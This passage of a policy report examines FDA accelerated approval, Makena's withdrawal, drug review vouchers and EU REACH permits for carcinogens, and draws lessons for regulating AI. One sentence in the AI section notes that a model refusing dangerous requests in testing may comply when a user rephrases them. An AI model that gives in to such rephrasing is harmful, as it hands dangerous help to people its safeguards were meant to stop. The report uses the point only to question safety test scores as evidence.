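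Naci and colleagues also compared the benefits of early access with its cost to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. They estimated that 178,708 patients gained 76,164 years of life, an average of about five months each. Three approvals, for skin and lung cancer, accounted for 68 per cent of that gain. More than half of the patients took a drug with no proven survival benefit, and 17 per cent took one for a use that later lost its approval.

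Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, an average of about $263,000 for each year of life gained. That is close to the $250,000 a year implied by valuing a statistical life at $10 million, so by that measure the benefits roughly matched the cost. The cost per year of life ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma drugs to $4.5 million for breast cancer drugs. The gains may be overstated, because when Naci and colleagues could not tell which use a prescription was for, they assumed it was one that prolonged life.

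The FDA could not have known in advance which three approvals would do the most good, which is a strong reason to approve some drugs early. It is also a reason to finish the trials quickly, because patients who take a drug that doesn't work don't benefit from the success of the others.

### Twelve years of Makena

The FDA approved Makena, a weekly hormone injection, in February 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth in women who had already had one. In the trial behind that decision, fewer women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks. The trial did not show that fewer babies died or fell ill, and it was not designed to test this. The FDA judged that later births would probably mean healthier babies and required a second trial to check.

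The second trial was nearly four times as large. It found no significant effect on babies' health or on births before 35 weeks, according to *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023). The surrogate had therefore failed both because later births had not led to healthier babies and because the larger trial could not confirm that the drug delayed births.

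The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, and its maker requested a hearing nine days later. The agency took ten months to grant the hearing and another 14 months to hold it. Covis, which had bought that company, argued that the women in the second trial, most of them outside the United States, were already at lower risk. FDA staff looked for a benefit among higher-risk women and found none. The agency's outside advisers voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not verified a benefit to babies, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show the drug prevented premature births.

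In April 2023 FDA leaders withdrew approval of Makena and its generic versions, 12 years after the agency approved the drug and two and a half years after its staff proposed the withdrawal. It was the first time the agency had formally forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market, according to Fortune (2023). Other companies had withdrawn their drugs voluntarily once the FDA made its intentions clear. Makena can cause blood clots and depression, so women were taking a risk for no confirmed benefit. Medical Economics reported that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, spent nearly $700 million on the drug from 2018 to 2021.

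### The powers Congress added

Makena's maker finished its confirmatory trial, but in 2022 the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found 104 accelerated approvals with incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of them, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, and four of those had trials that were between five and nearly 12 years late.

Congress changed the law that December. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and it can set a deadline for the company to finish the trial. Companies must report their progress every six months. The agency can also withdraw a drug after a written appeal and a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, without a public hearing like Makena's.

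The FDA first used the faster withdrawal procedure in February 2024, on the blood-cancer drug Pepaxto, according to RAPS (2024), a society of regulatory specialists. It had proposed the withdrawal in July 2023, so the process took about seven months, compared with 30 for Makena. But Pepaxto's maker had stopped selling the drug in the United States in 2021, and a company with more revenue at stake might fight a withdrawal harder.

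The power to require companies to start trials early may be more useful. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies finished confirmatory trials faster when they had begun them before approval. Part of the difference may be because companies with a promising drug have more reason to start early.

It is too soon to credit the law with faster withdrawals in general. Among the cancer drugs that Liu and colleagues followed, the time to withdrawal had already fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6. Some older cases also remain unresolved. Eteplirsen, a treatment for muscular dystrophy, received approval in 2016 but still had no confirmed benefit eight years later, according to an inspector general's report covered in BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA’s Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs*.

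### Vouchers for tropical medicines

In 2007, Congress created a different reward, the priority review voucher, for companies that win FDA approval for a treatment or vaccine against a listed tropical disease. The holder can use the voucher to have the FDA review another product within six months instead of ten. That product can be for any condition, including one common in rich countries, but it still has to meet the usual standards of evidence.

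Most people with tropical diseases are too poor to pay much for medicine, so the voucher was meant to provide the profit that sales of the medicine would not. Companies can sell vouchers to one another any number of times, and vouchers have recently sold for about $100 million. *Priority without progress* (Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim, 2026) examined all 14 vouchers that the FDA awarded for tropical diseases up to 2024.

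| Product | Earlier history | What happened to the voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Miltefosine, for leishmaniasis | Approved in India 12 years before the FDA's decision | Gilead bought it for $125 million |
| Benznidazole, for Chagas disease | On sale since 1971; FDA approval came in 2017 | Novo Nordisk bought it for an unknown price |
| Vaxchora, a cholera vaccine | Europe had licensed an earlier version in the 1990s | Gilead bought it for $290 million |
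| Bedaquiline, for tuberculosis | First approved in the United States | Johnson & Johnson used it |
| Ixchiq, a chikungunya vaccine | First approved in the United States | Novartis bought it for $103 million |

Seven of the 14 products were already in use in a country with the disease before the FDA approved them. The voucher could not have led to the invention of drugs that patients were already taking. Goh and colleagues report that FDA approval came a median of 8.7 years after first use in such a country, but that median describes few of the products well, because half had not been used in such a country before approval and two had been in use for nearly 50 years.

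Miltefosine is the clearest case. A company bought the drug for $8.5 million in 2008. Its successor, Knight Therapeutics, collected existing studies, won FDA approval in 2014 and sold the voucher for almost 15 times the drug's purchase price. The approval did little for patients. A course came to cost about $48,000 in the United States, compared with $1.33 in Pakistan, and shortages continued in Asia.

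Bedaquiline did far more good. Health services have delivered about 800,000 courses of it in more than 150 countries. The voucher may not deserve the credit, because the Gates Foundation and the US aid agency also helped fund the drug. Even so, rewarding the development of a new tuberculosis drug makes more sense than rewarding an application to register a drug from the 1970s. Goh and colleagues want Congress to link vouchers to fair prices and to registration in the countries that need the medicine.

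### Faster reviews for national priorities

In June 2025 Commissioner Marty Makary announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which had a much wider range of purposes. The voucher, which companies couldn't sell, promised a decision in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. According to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, a product could qualify by addressing a health crisis, offering a breakthrough therapy, meeting a large medical need, moving manufacturing to the United States, or making medicine more affordable.

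Affordability was added to the list later. FDA Law Blog's *And We're Off* gives the example of a company that lowers the US price of "a drug or drugs", so the price cut need not apply to the product under review. The addition was controversial because the FDA had long maintained that it does not regulate prices, as Mondaq noted.

The FDA awarded the first nine vouchers on October 16, 2025. Less than eight weeks later, it approved the first product, an antibiotic whose approval was meant to strengthen domestic manufacturing. By November 2026, it had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the products, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). Several, including a gene therapy for inherited deafness and Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill, reached the market at least eight months early.

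The short review target excludes some of the work. FDA's *FAQs* describe a period of about 60 days before the full application, when companies must submit manufacturing data and draft labels, followed by a brief check that the application is complete. The agency tightened these requirements after its early experience with the pilot. With preparation included, the process takes closer to four months than one.

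### Safety concerns and legal objections

FDA staff were uneasy about the pace of the agency's expedited drug program. Perrone (2026) reported in January, in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, that Lilly had wanted the agency to check its application for missing information in one week instead of the standard 60 days, and that they settled on two weeks. Key chemistry data appeared to be missing, according to a person involved, and a senior official told reviewers that they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. A health department spokesman declined to discuss the details but said reviewers can "adjust timelines as needed".

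The same month, Reuters reported that the FDA had delayed two other reviews in the programme, partly over safety concerns. One patient had died while taking one of the drugs, though the drug may not have caused the death. The delays suggest that officials could still slow down when they saw a warning sign, and that a two-month target was unrealistic for some products. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, who co-wrote the studies of cancer drugs and tropical vouchers, told Perrone that the FDA could not do its usual detailed review in two months. Peter Stein, a former head of the agency's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

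The legal objections concerned who had authority to approve the drugs. Congress had authorised the FDA's older fast-track programmes, but Makary set up this one without a new law or regulation. George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's drug director, declined to sign approvals under it, and so did Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner, according to Perrone's sources. The sources also said senior officials voted on approvals while the scientists who had reviewed the data did not.

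The agency disputes that account of the votes. It says its review council gives only non-binding advice, its specialist centres make the decisions, and every product must meet the normal standards. Dan Troy, the FDA's top lawyer under President George W. Bush, said the commissioner has broad discretion to reorganise reviews, but warned that a later administration could easily end a programme with no rules behind it.

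Another worry was favouritism. When the White House announced that Lilly and Novo Nordisk would cut the prices of their obesity drugs, FDA staff had to rush to prepare vouchers for both companies in time for the president's news conference. Lower prices would help many patients afford treatment, but they are not evidence that a company's next drug is safe, and reviewers who know that the White House has made a deal may find it harder to refuse approval. RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* reports that even drug companies' trade groups asked how the programme worked.

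A faster review can still be worth some risk. Suppose a pill would save 600 lives a year, and a voucher brings it to market eight months early, saving 400 more people. Suppose the hurried review also adds a 1 per cent chance of missing a side effect that would kill 6,000 people before the FDA withdrew the pill, or 60 expected deaths. The voucher would save lives on balance unless the added chance was above 6.7 per cent. This calculation is the same whether or not the company promised to cut prices, because the promise affects only which drug gets the faster review. Patients waiting for a more useful drug may lose out if the FDA moves reviewers away from it, and the agency's drug centre had lost about a fifth of its staff over the previous year.

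Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. On November 12, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme. McGovern writes that the health department denied this and said it was still using feedback from a June hearing to refine the pilot. Nine drugs remained in the programme, and career scientists were back in charge of their timelines.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

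AI regulators will also have to decide whether to accept evidence that is quick to collect. A high score on a safety test is a surrogate, since a model that refuses dangerous requests in a laboratory may comply when a determined user rephrases them. The rate at which doctors agree with an AI that renews prescriptions is also a surrogate. A regulator that approves a product on such evidence could copy the 2022 law and require the better study to be under way first.

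Vouchers also suggest a way to reward an AI company without formally lowering a standard. A regulator could move a developer that promised jobs to the front of the queue for the weapons test and leave the test unchanged. But Lilly's application is a reason for caution, because officials under pressure to meet a deadline may skip steps.

The comparison with drugs is weaker for general-purpose AI. A drug's label states which patients it is for, and researchers can count them and compare their survival with that of similar patients on another treatment. A general-purpose model has users with thousands of aims, and the people it endangers may never use it. No trial of ordinary size could measure a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe, whereas Liu and colleagues could count the drugs that prolonged life.

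Confirming safety could also take too long. The cancer drugs in that study took up to 3.6 years on average to get regular approval, and an AI developer might replace its model several times in that period. Few people would then still use the version tested in the trial, and the results would apply to the new version only if the regulator could show that it behaved like the old one.

Withdrawing a drug also differs from withdrawing an AI model. Makena stayed on sale for two and a half years while the company contested its removal, but the drug could harm only the women who took it and their babies. A company could switch off an AI model within hours if it ran the model only on its own computers, but not if it had published the weights. Pharmacies take much longer than that to use up or return their stock of a drug.

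## EU permits for hazardous chemicals on socio-economic grounds

Under EU chemicals law, a company can get a permit to use a chemical that causes cancer if its profits, its workers' jobs and other benefits outweigh the expected harm, and if nothing suitable could replace the chemical. This is a more direct trade than the FDA makes when it offers drug companies a faster review for promising lower prices, because their drugs must still meet the usual safety standards.

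The EU's REACH regulation of 2006 (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) has an annex listing substances of very high concern, including some that cause cancer or harm reproduction. After each substance's "sunset date", companies need a permit, called an authorisation, to use it or sell it for use, unless the list exempts that use.

### Two conditions

The European Commission must grant a permit if the applicant shows that the risk is adequately controlled, which usually means keeping exposure below the level where harm may begin. But for many carcinogens, scientists can't identify a safe level. For these chemicals, and for applicants who can't show adequate control, the Commission may grant a permit only if the socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk to health or the environment and no suitable alternative substance or technology exists. This rule is in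 Article 60(4) of REACH, in the chapter *Granting of authorisations* (2016). The great majority of applicants can't show adequate control and often have to rely on this rule, according to *Socio-economic assessment and REACH authorisation* (2021), a report by the environmental law charity ClientEarth.

Under the first condition alone, the Commission would weigh benefits against risks. Profits and jobs count as benefits, although the permit requirement exists to protect health and the environment, and the law sets no number of cancers above which the Commission must refuse. The second condition makes the test much stricter. If an AI law had a similar condition, the developer that wants to skip a weapons test would have to show that drug laboratories could not use an older, tested model instead. If they could, the application would fail no matter how many jobs the developer promised.

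To decide whether an alternative is suitable, the Commission has to consider whether switching would reduce the overall risk and whether the alternative is technically and economically feasible "for the applicant". A company with old machinery may therefore get a permit even if its competitors have already switched.

### Who examines an application

The applicant submits an analysis of alternatives and a chemical safety report, which describes exposure and precautions. On the socio-economic route, it also submits an estimate of the losses a refusal would cause. If it could switch to an alternative later, it adds a substitution plan.

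Two committees at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) examine these documents. The Committee for Risk Assessment judges how much harm to expect and whether the precautions are adequate. The Committee for Socio-economic Analysis compares the costs and benefits and checks the claims about alternatives. The experts who estimate the number of cancer cases therefore don't have to weigh them against jobs. The Commission then drafts a decision, and a committee of member states votes on it.

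ECHA also asks the public for information about alternatives, which lets competitors contradict the applicant. A company that sells a safer product has good reason to do so. Its evidence may be biased too, but the committees hear from someone who knows the technology and wants a different result.

Each permit has a review date. A company that wants to continue after that date has to submit a new report and show that it still qualifies.

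### Chromium and food cans

The steelmaker ArcelorMittal applied in May 2022 to keep using chromium trioxide, a carcinogen, at one plant in France and one in Spain. The plants use it to put an inert coating on steel for food cans. The danger is mainly to workers and people living nearby.

ECHA's *Opinion on an Application for Authorisation* (2023) reports that continued use until the end of 2028 might cause about 0.144 extra cancers, or one case for every seven similar permits. ECHA's socio-economic committee valued that risk at €393,709, or about €2.7 million per case, based on what people are willing to pay to avoid it.

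The committee estimated that refusing the permit would cost between €40.5 million and €100 million, including lost profits for ArcelorMittal and its suppliers, higher costs for can-makers, the social cost of job losses, and damage from higher carbon dioxide emissions. The benefits of granting it were therefore at least 100 times the monetised risk. If every cancer were fatal and the committee had used €10 million per death, close to the usual American value of a statistical life, the benefits would still have been about 28 times the risk.

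The total risk is small partly because few people face it. The plants have between 100 and 500 directly exposed workers. If 100 workers bore the whole risk, each would have about a 1 in 700 chance of getting cancer from the work. If 500 did, the chance would be about 1 in 3,500. The real figures are lower because nearby residents and other workers bear some of the risk, but an individual worker might still consider it serious, which a comparison of totals doesn't show.

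Whether ArcelorMittal needed the chemical was harder to decide. The company had considered two alternatives, a low-tin steel and a coating made with trivalent chromium. The committee found that neither was yet feasible for the company at a similar level of performance, although there was evidence that feasible alternatives existed elsewhere in the EU. The committee found ArcelorMittal's plan to switch credible and recommended a permit until the end of 2028, as the company had asked.

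### Counting lost profits and jobs

When a plant closes, its owner's loss can be much larger than society's. Customers may buy from a rival, which earns some of the lost profit, and most workers eventually find other jobs. ClientEarth notes that the result depends on whether analysts consider the company's situation or society's.

Such corrections would hardly matter in ArcelorMittal's case, because the risk would outweigh the benefits only if the committee's lowest estimate of those benefits were about 100 times too high. But the same corrections could easily change the result for a more dangerous plant.

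Suppose a five-year permit is expected to cause five cancers, valued at €13.7 million at the rate ECHA's committee used. Closing the plant would end profits of €5 million a year, cost €3 million in dismantling and clean-up, and eliminate 150 jobs that each pay €40,000 a year. For simplicity, the next table counts only lost wages for the workers and does not discount later years.

| After a refusal | Lost profits | Lost wages | Closure costs | Total benefit of the permit | Benefit minus risk |
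|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival replaces the output; workers need a year to find jobs | €25m | €6m | €3m | €34m | +€20.3m |
| No rival replaces the output; workers need three months | €25m | €1.5m | €3m | €29.5m | +€15.8m |
| Rivals earn the same profits after a year; workers need a year | €5m | €6m | €3m | €14m | +€0.3m |
| Rivals earn the same profits after a year; workers need three months | €5m | €1.5m | €3m | €9.5m | −€4.2m |

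An applicant that counted five years of wages would claim €30 million for the jobs alone. But lost wages understate the harm to people who become ill or have to accept lower pay in their next job.

It also matters how the rivals make the product. If they use the same chemical in another European town, the refusal only moves the cancers there. If they are outside the EU, Europe loses the profits and foreign workers bear the risk. The refusal clearly makes sense if the rivals use something safer, but then a suitable alternative probably exists, and the application should be likely to fail even before anyone considers jobs.

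Applicants write the first version of these analyses, and critics, including ChemSec, a non-profit that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, have questioned their quality. ChemSec's *Lost at SEA* also argues that the socio-economic committee's opinion strongly influences the Commission's decision. In one case, the risk committee found in 2014 that the applicants had not shown that they adequately controlled the danger to workers. The socio-economic committee found their analysis of the benefits deficient but still supported a permit, partly on the basis of a "qualitative analysis", according to a judgment on BAILII, a legal database. Such deficiencies could decide a case when the benefits and risks are close, though a committee may reasonably overlook them when the benefits are 100 times the risk.

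### Sweden's challenge over lead pigments

The first of two major court defeats for the Commission concerned lead chromates, bright and durable pigments that can cause cancer and harm reproduction. In November 2013 DCC Maastricht applied to keep selling two of them for six uses. It said they were needed for products such as warning signs, cranes, steel bridges and car boot covers.

The evidence for this need was weak. One respondent to the public consultation said that alternatives were available for all six uses under certain conditions. Two member states and Norway reported that nobody in their countries used the pigments in yellow road paint, and one of those states had banned that use 20 years earlier. Twenty-three member states still voted for the permit, while three voted against it and two abstained. The Commission granted it in September 2016.

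The permit allowed the pigments only where no other substance could perform as well as the product required. DCC Maastricht's customers had until June 2017 to send ECHA detailed proof that they needed the pigments. Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the permit in March 2019.

The Commission lost most of its appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Commission v Sweden* (2021). The court held that the condition on performance was not a real restriction, because it only repeated what the law already required. By asking customers for evidence after granting the permit, the Commission had also shown that it was still unsure whether alternatives existed. It could accept negligible uncertainty, but it could not grant a permit first and check for alternatives later. US drug law expressly allows that kind of arrangement through accelerated approval.

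The Commission acknowledged that alternatives were on the market but argued that they performed less well, and said it had chosen to accept no loss of performance. The court replied that such a standard would be unlawful, because it would prevent the substitution that REACH is meant to encourage. The court seems right, because almost any established product is better than its substitutes in some respect. Under the Commission's standard, a company could keep using a dangerous chemical because it produced a slightly brighter yellow.

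The court annulled the permit but kept it in force until the Commission made a new decision. REACH lets a company that applied in time continue using or selling a chemical until the Commission decides, so ending the permit immediately would have freed DCC Maastricht from its limits of 2,100 tonnes a year for one pigment and 900 for the other.

An official quoted in the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019) welcomed the earlier ruling as good for companies already developing safer products, saying that it "should pay off to be in the lead". ChemSec and ClientEarth had complained that permits granted despite suitable alternatives reward "the laggards". Project XL created a similar problem when it gave companies little credit for pollution they had already cut.

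### Parliament's challenge over chromium trioxide

The second case concerned a much broader permit for chromium trioxide. The German company Lanxess applied in 2015 for six uses, according to the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023), a Danish summary and text of the judgment. The uses included chrome plating and treating metal surfaces for aircraft, cars and buildings.

The European Parliament objected to the draft permit in 2019. In its reply, the European Commission (2019) proposed granting it with conditions and collecting more information later to deal with "the remaining uncertainties in the risk assessment". The Commission granted the permit in December 2020, and Parliament sued. The European Commission (2020) had also rejected Parliament's claim that uncertainty about alternatives made another draft permit unlawful.

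In April 2023 the Court of Justice upheld both of Parliament's objections and annulled most of the permit. The Court accepted that every scientific assessment involves some uncertainty, but found that the Commission had not adequately assessed either the risk or the alternatives.

The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025) explains what applicants must now provide.

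| Subject | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| The use | A description precise enough for a meaningful search for alternatives; "various items" is too broad |
| The need for the chemical | Why the product needs each function, and at what level of performance |
| Exposure | Measurements that represent every site, or proof that unmeasured sites work in a similar way |
| Customers' demands | Strong evidence that customers can't accept a lower performance, if the applicant relies on this |

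Applicants can group products that need similar performance instead of analysing every bolt or tap separately, as long as inspectors can tell which group a product belongs to. This is a sensible compromise, since a manufacturer of thousands of parts could never finish a separate analysis for each. But a permit for plating in general would be too broad, because it would cover decorative parts that don't need the chromium along with aircraft parts that do.

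The ruling also led the European Commission to check other companies' pending applications. It found that 12 did not comply, mostly because the applicants had not justified the functions and performance they said they needed, and it asked those applicants for more information.

The court kept the annulled permit in force for a year so that its safety conditions would continue to apply. That year ended in April 2024, but the Commission had still not made a new decision by May 2025. Companies that the permit had covered could keep using chromium trioxide under the rule for pending applications, but they no longer had to follow the permit's conditions or monitoring requirements. The workers Parliament had wanted to protect by challenging the permit therefore had fewer legal protections under REACH than before it won the case. Some companies may have kept the safeguards voluntarily, as the holder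 of another annulled permit had done with at least some of its conditions.

An AI regulator could avoid this by ending the right to continue after a fixed time, or by applying basic safeguards to every company waiting for a decision.

### Complaints about leniency and delay

Campaigners complain that the Commission grants permits too easily. *Legal trouble brings chemical burns for European Commission* (Hunter, 2021), published by the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, criticised the Commission's "permissive attitude to toxic chemicals". The two judgments partly support this complaint, because in both cases the Commission granted a permit without the evidence the law required. ClientEarth's *Open letter*, written after the lead ruling, complained that the Commission had repeated the same practices in later chromium permits.

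The Commission could refuse very few applications without being too lenient. Companies that can easily replace a chemical have no reason to apply, so the applicants are mostly those that find it hard to switch. A study of the literature and several example cases, published by Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2021), found that authorisation generally achieves its aims but recommended improvements. To measure how much substitution the system causes, researchers would need to know how many companies stopped using each chemical after it was listed, and how many would have stopped anyway. Some of those that stopped may have moved production abroad instead of substituting.

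Industry has stronger grounds to complain about delay. DCC Maastricht waited almost three years for its decision, and Lanxess waited about five. ArcelorMittal's application took nearly a year just to get through ECHA's committees. In its 2025 explanation of the chromium ruling, the European Commission acknowledged that receiving many more applications than it could handle had caused "considerable delays".

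Delay harms some applicants more than others. Companies that applied before the deadline for a permit to use chromium trioxide could keep using it after the sunset date in September 2017, so the wait gave them more than three years of use without permit conditions. A company that applies now has no such right. If it currently relies on another company's application and the Commission refuses that application, it must stop using the substance until it gets its own permit, and a small plating workshop might not survive the wait.

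### Reform plans, 2025 and 2026

The Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH. In May 2025 Stéphane Séjourné, one of its vice-presidents, said he wanted "fewer individual authorisations and more global restrictions", according to Agence Europe's *Revision of REACH regulation will be guided by “speeding up procedures”* (2025). A restriction is a ban or limit that applies to every company, so officials don't have to examine hundreds of separate applications.

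The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first draft of the REACH revision in September 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). A month later, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told ministers that there was no timeline for a new draft, according to Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation* (2025). On April 27, 2026, she announced that the Commission would not propose a revision, saying that businesses and citizens needed certainty, according to CDX's *No REACH Revision for Now* (2026). Chemical industry groups supported the decision and civil society groups opposed it, according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026).

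The Commission is still looking for ways to simplify the system through a committee procedure that involves member states but not Parliament, according to *REACH revision abandoned* (2026), a notice from the flame-retardant industry association pinfa. This would be quicker than new legislation but would give less influence to Parliament, which exposed the problems with the chromium permit.

REACH mostly assesses chemicals one at a time, although people are exposed to many at once. *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) describes a proposal that would change how the committees count risk. It would set an acceptable risk for the whole mixture and divide it among the chemicals according to how much each contributes. In August 2026, the Commission's environment department drew attention to research supporting the idea, but it is unclear whether an amendment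 will follow.

The EU has continued to adopt restrictions under the existing law. EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap* (2026) reports that 11 have been adopted since 2022 and six more are in the final stages of evaluation. Restrictions treat competitors alike and avoid most of the paperwork. But if officials exempt a whole industry, a company that could switch to something safer may benefit without having to explain why it hasn't.
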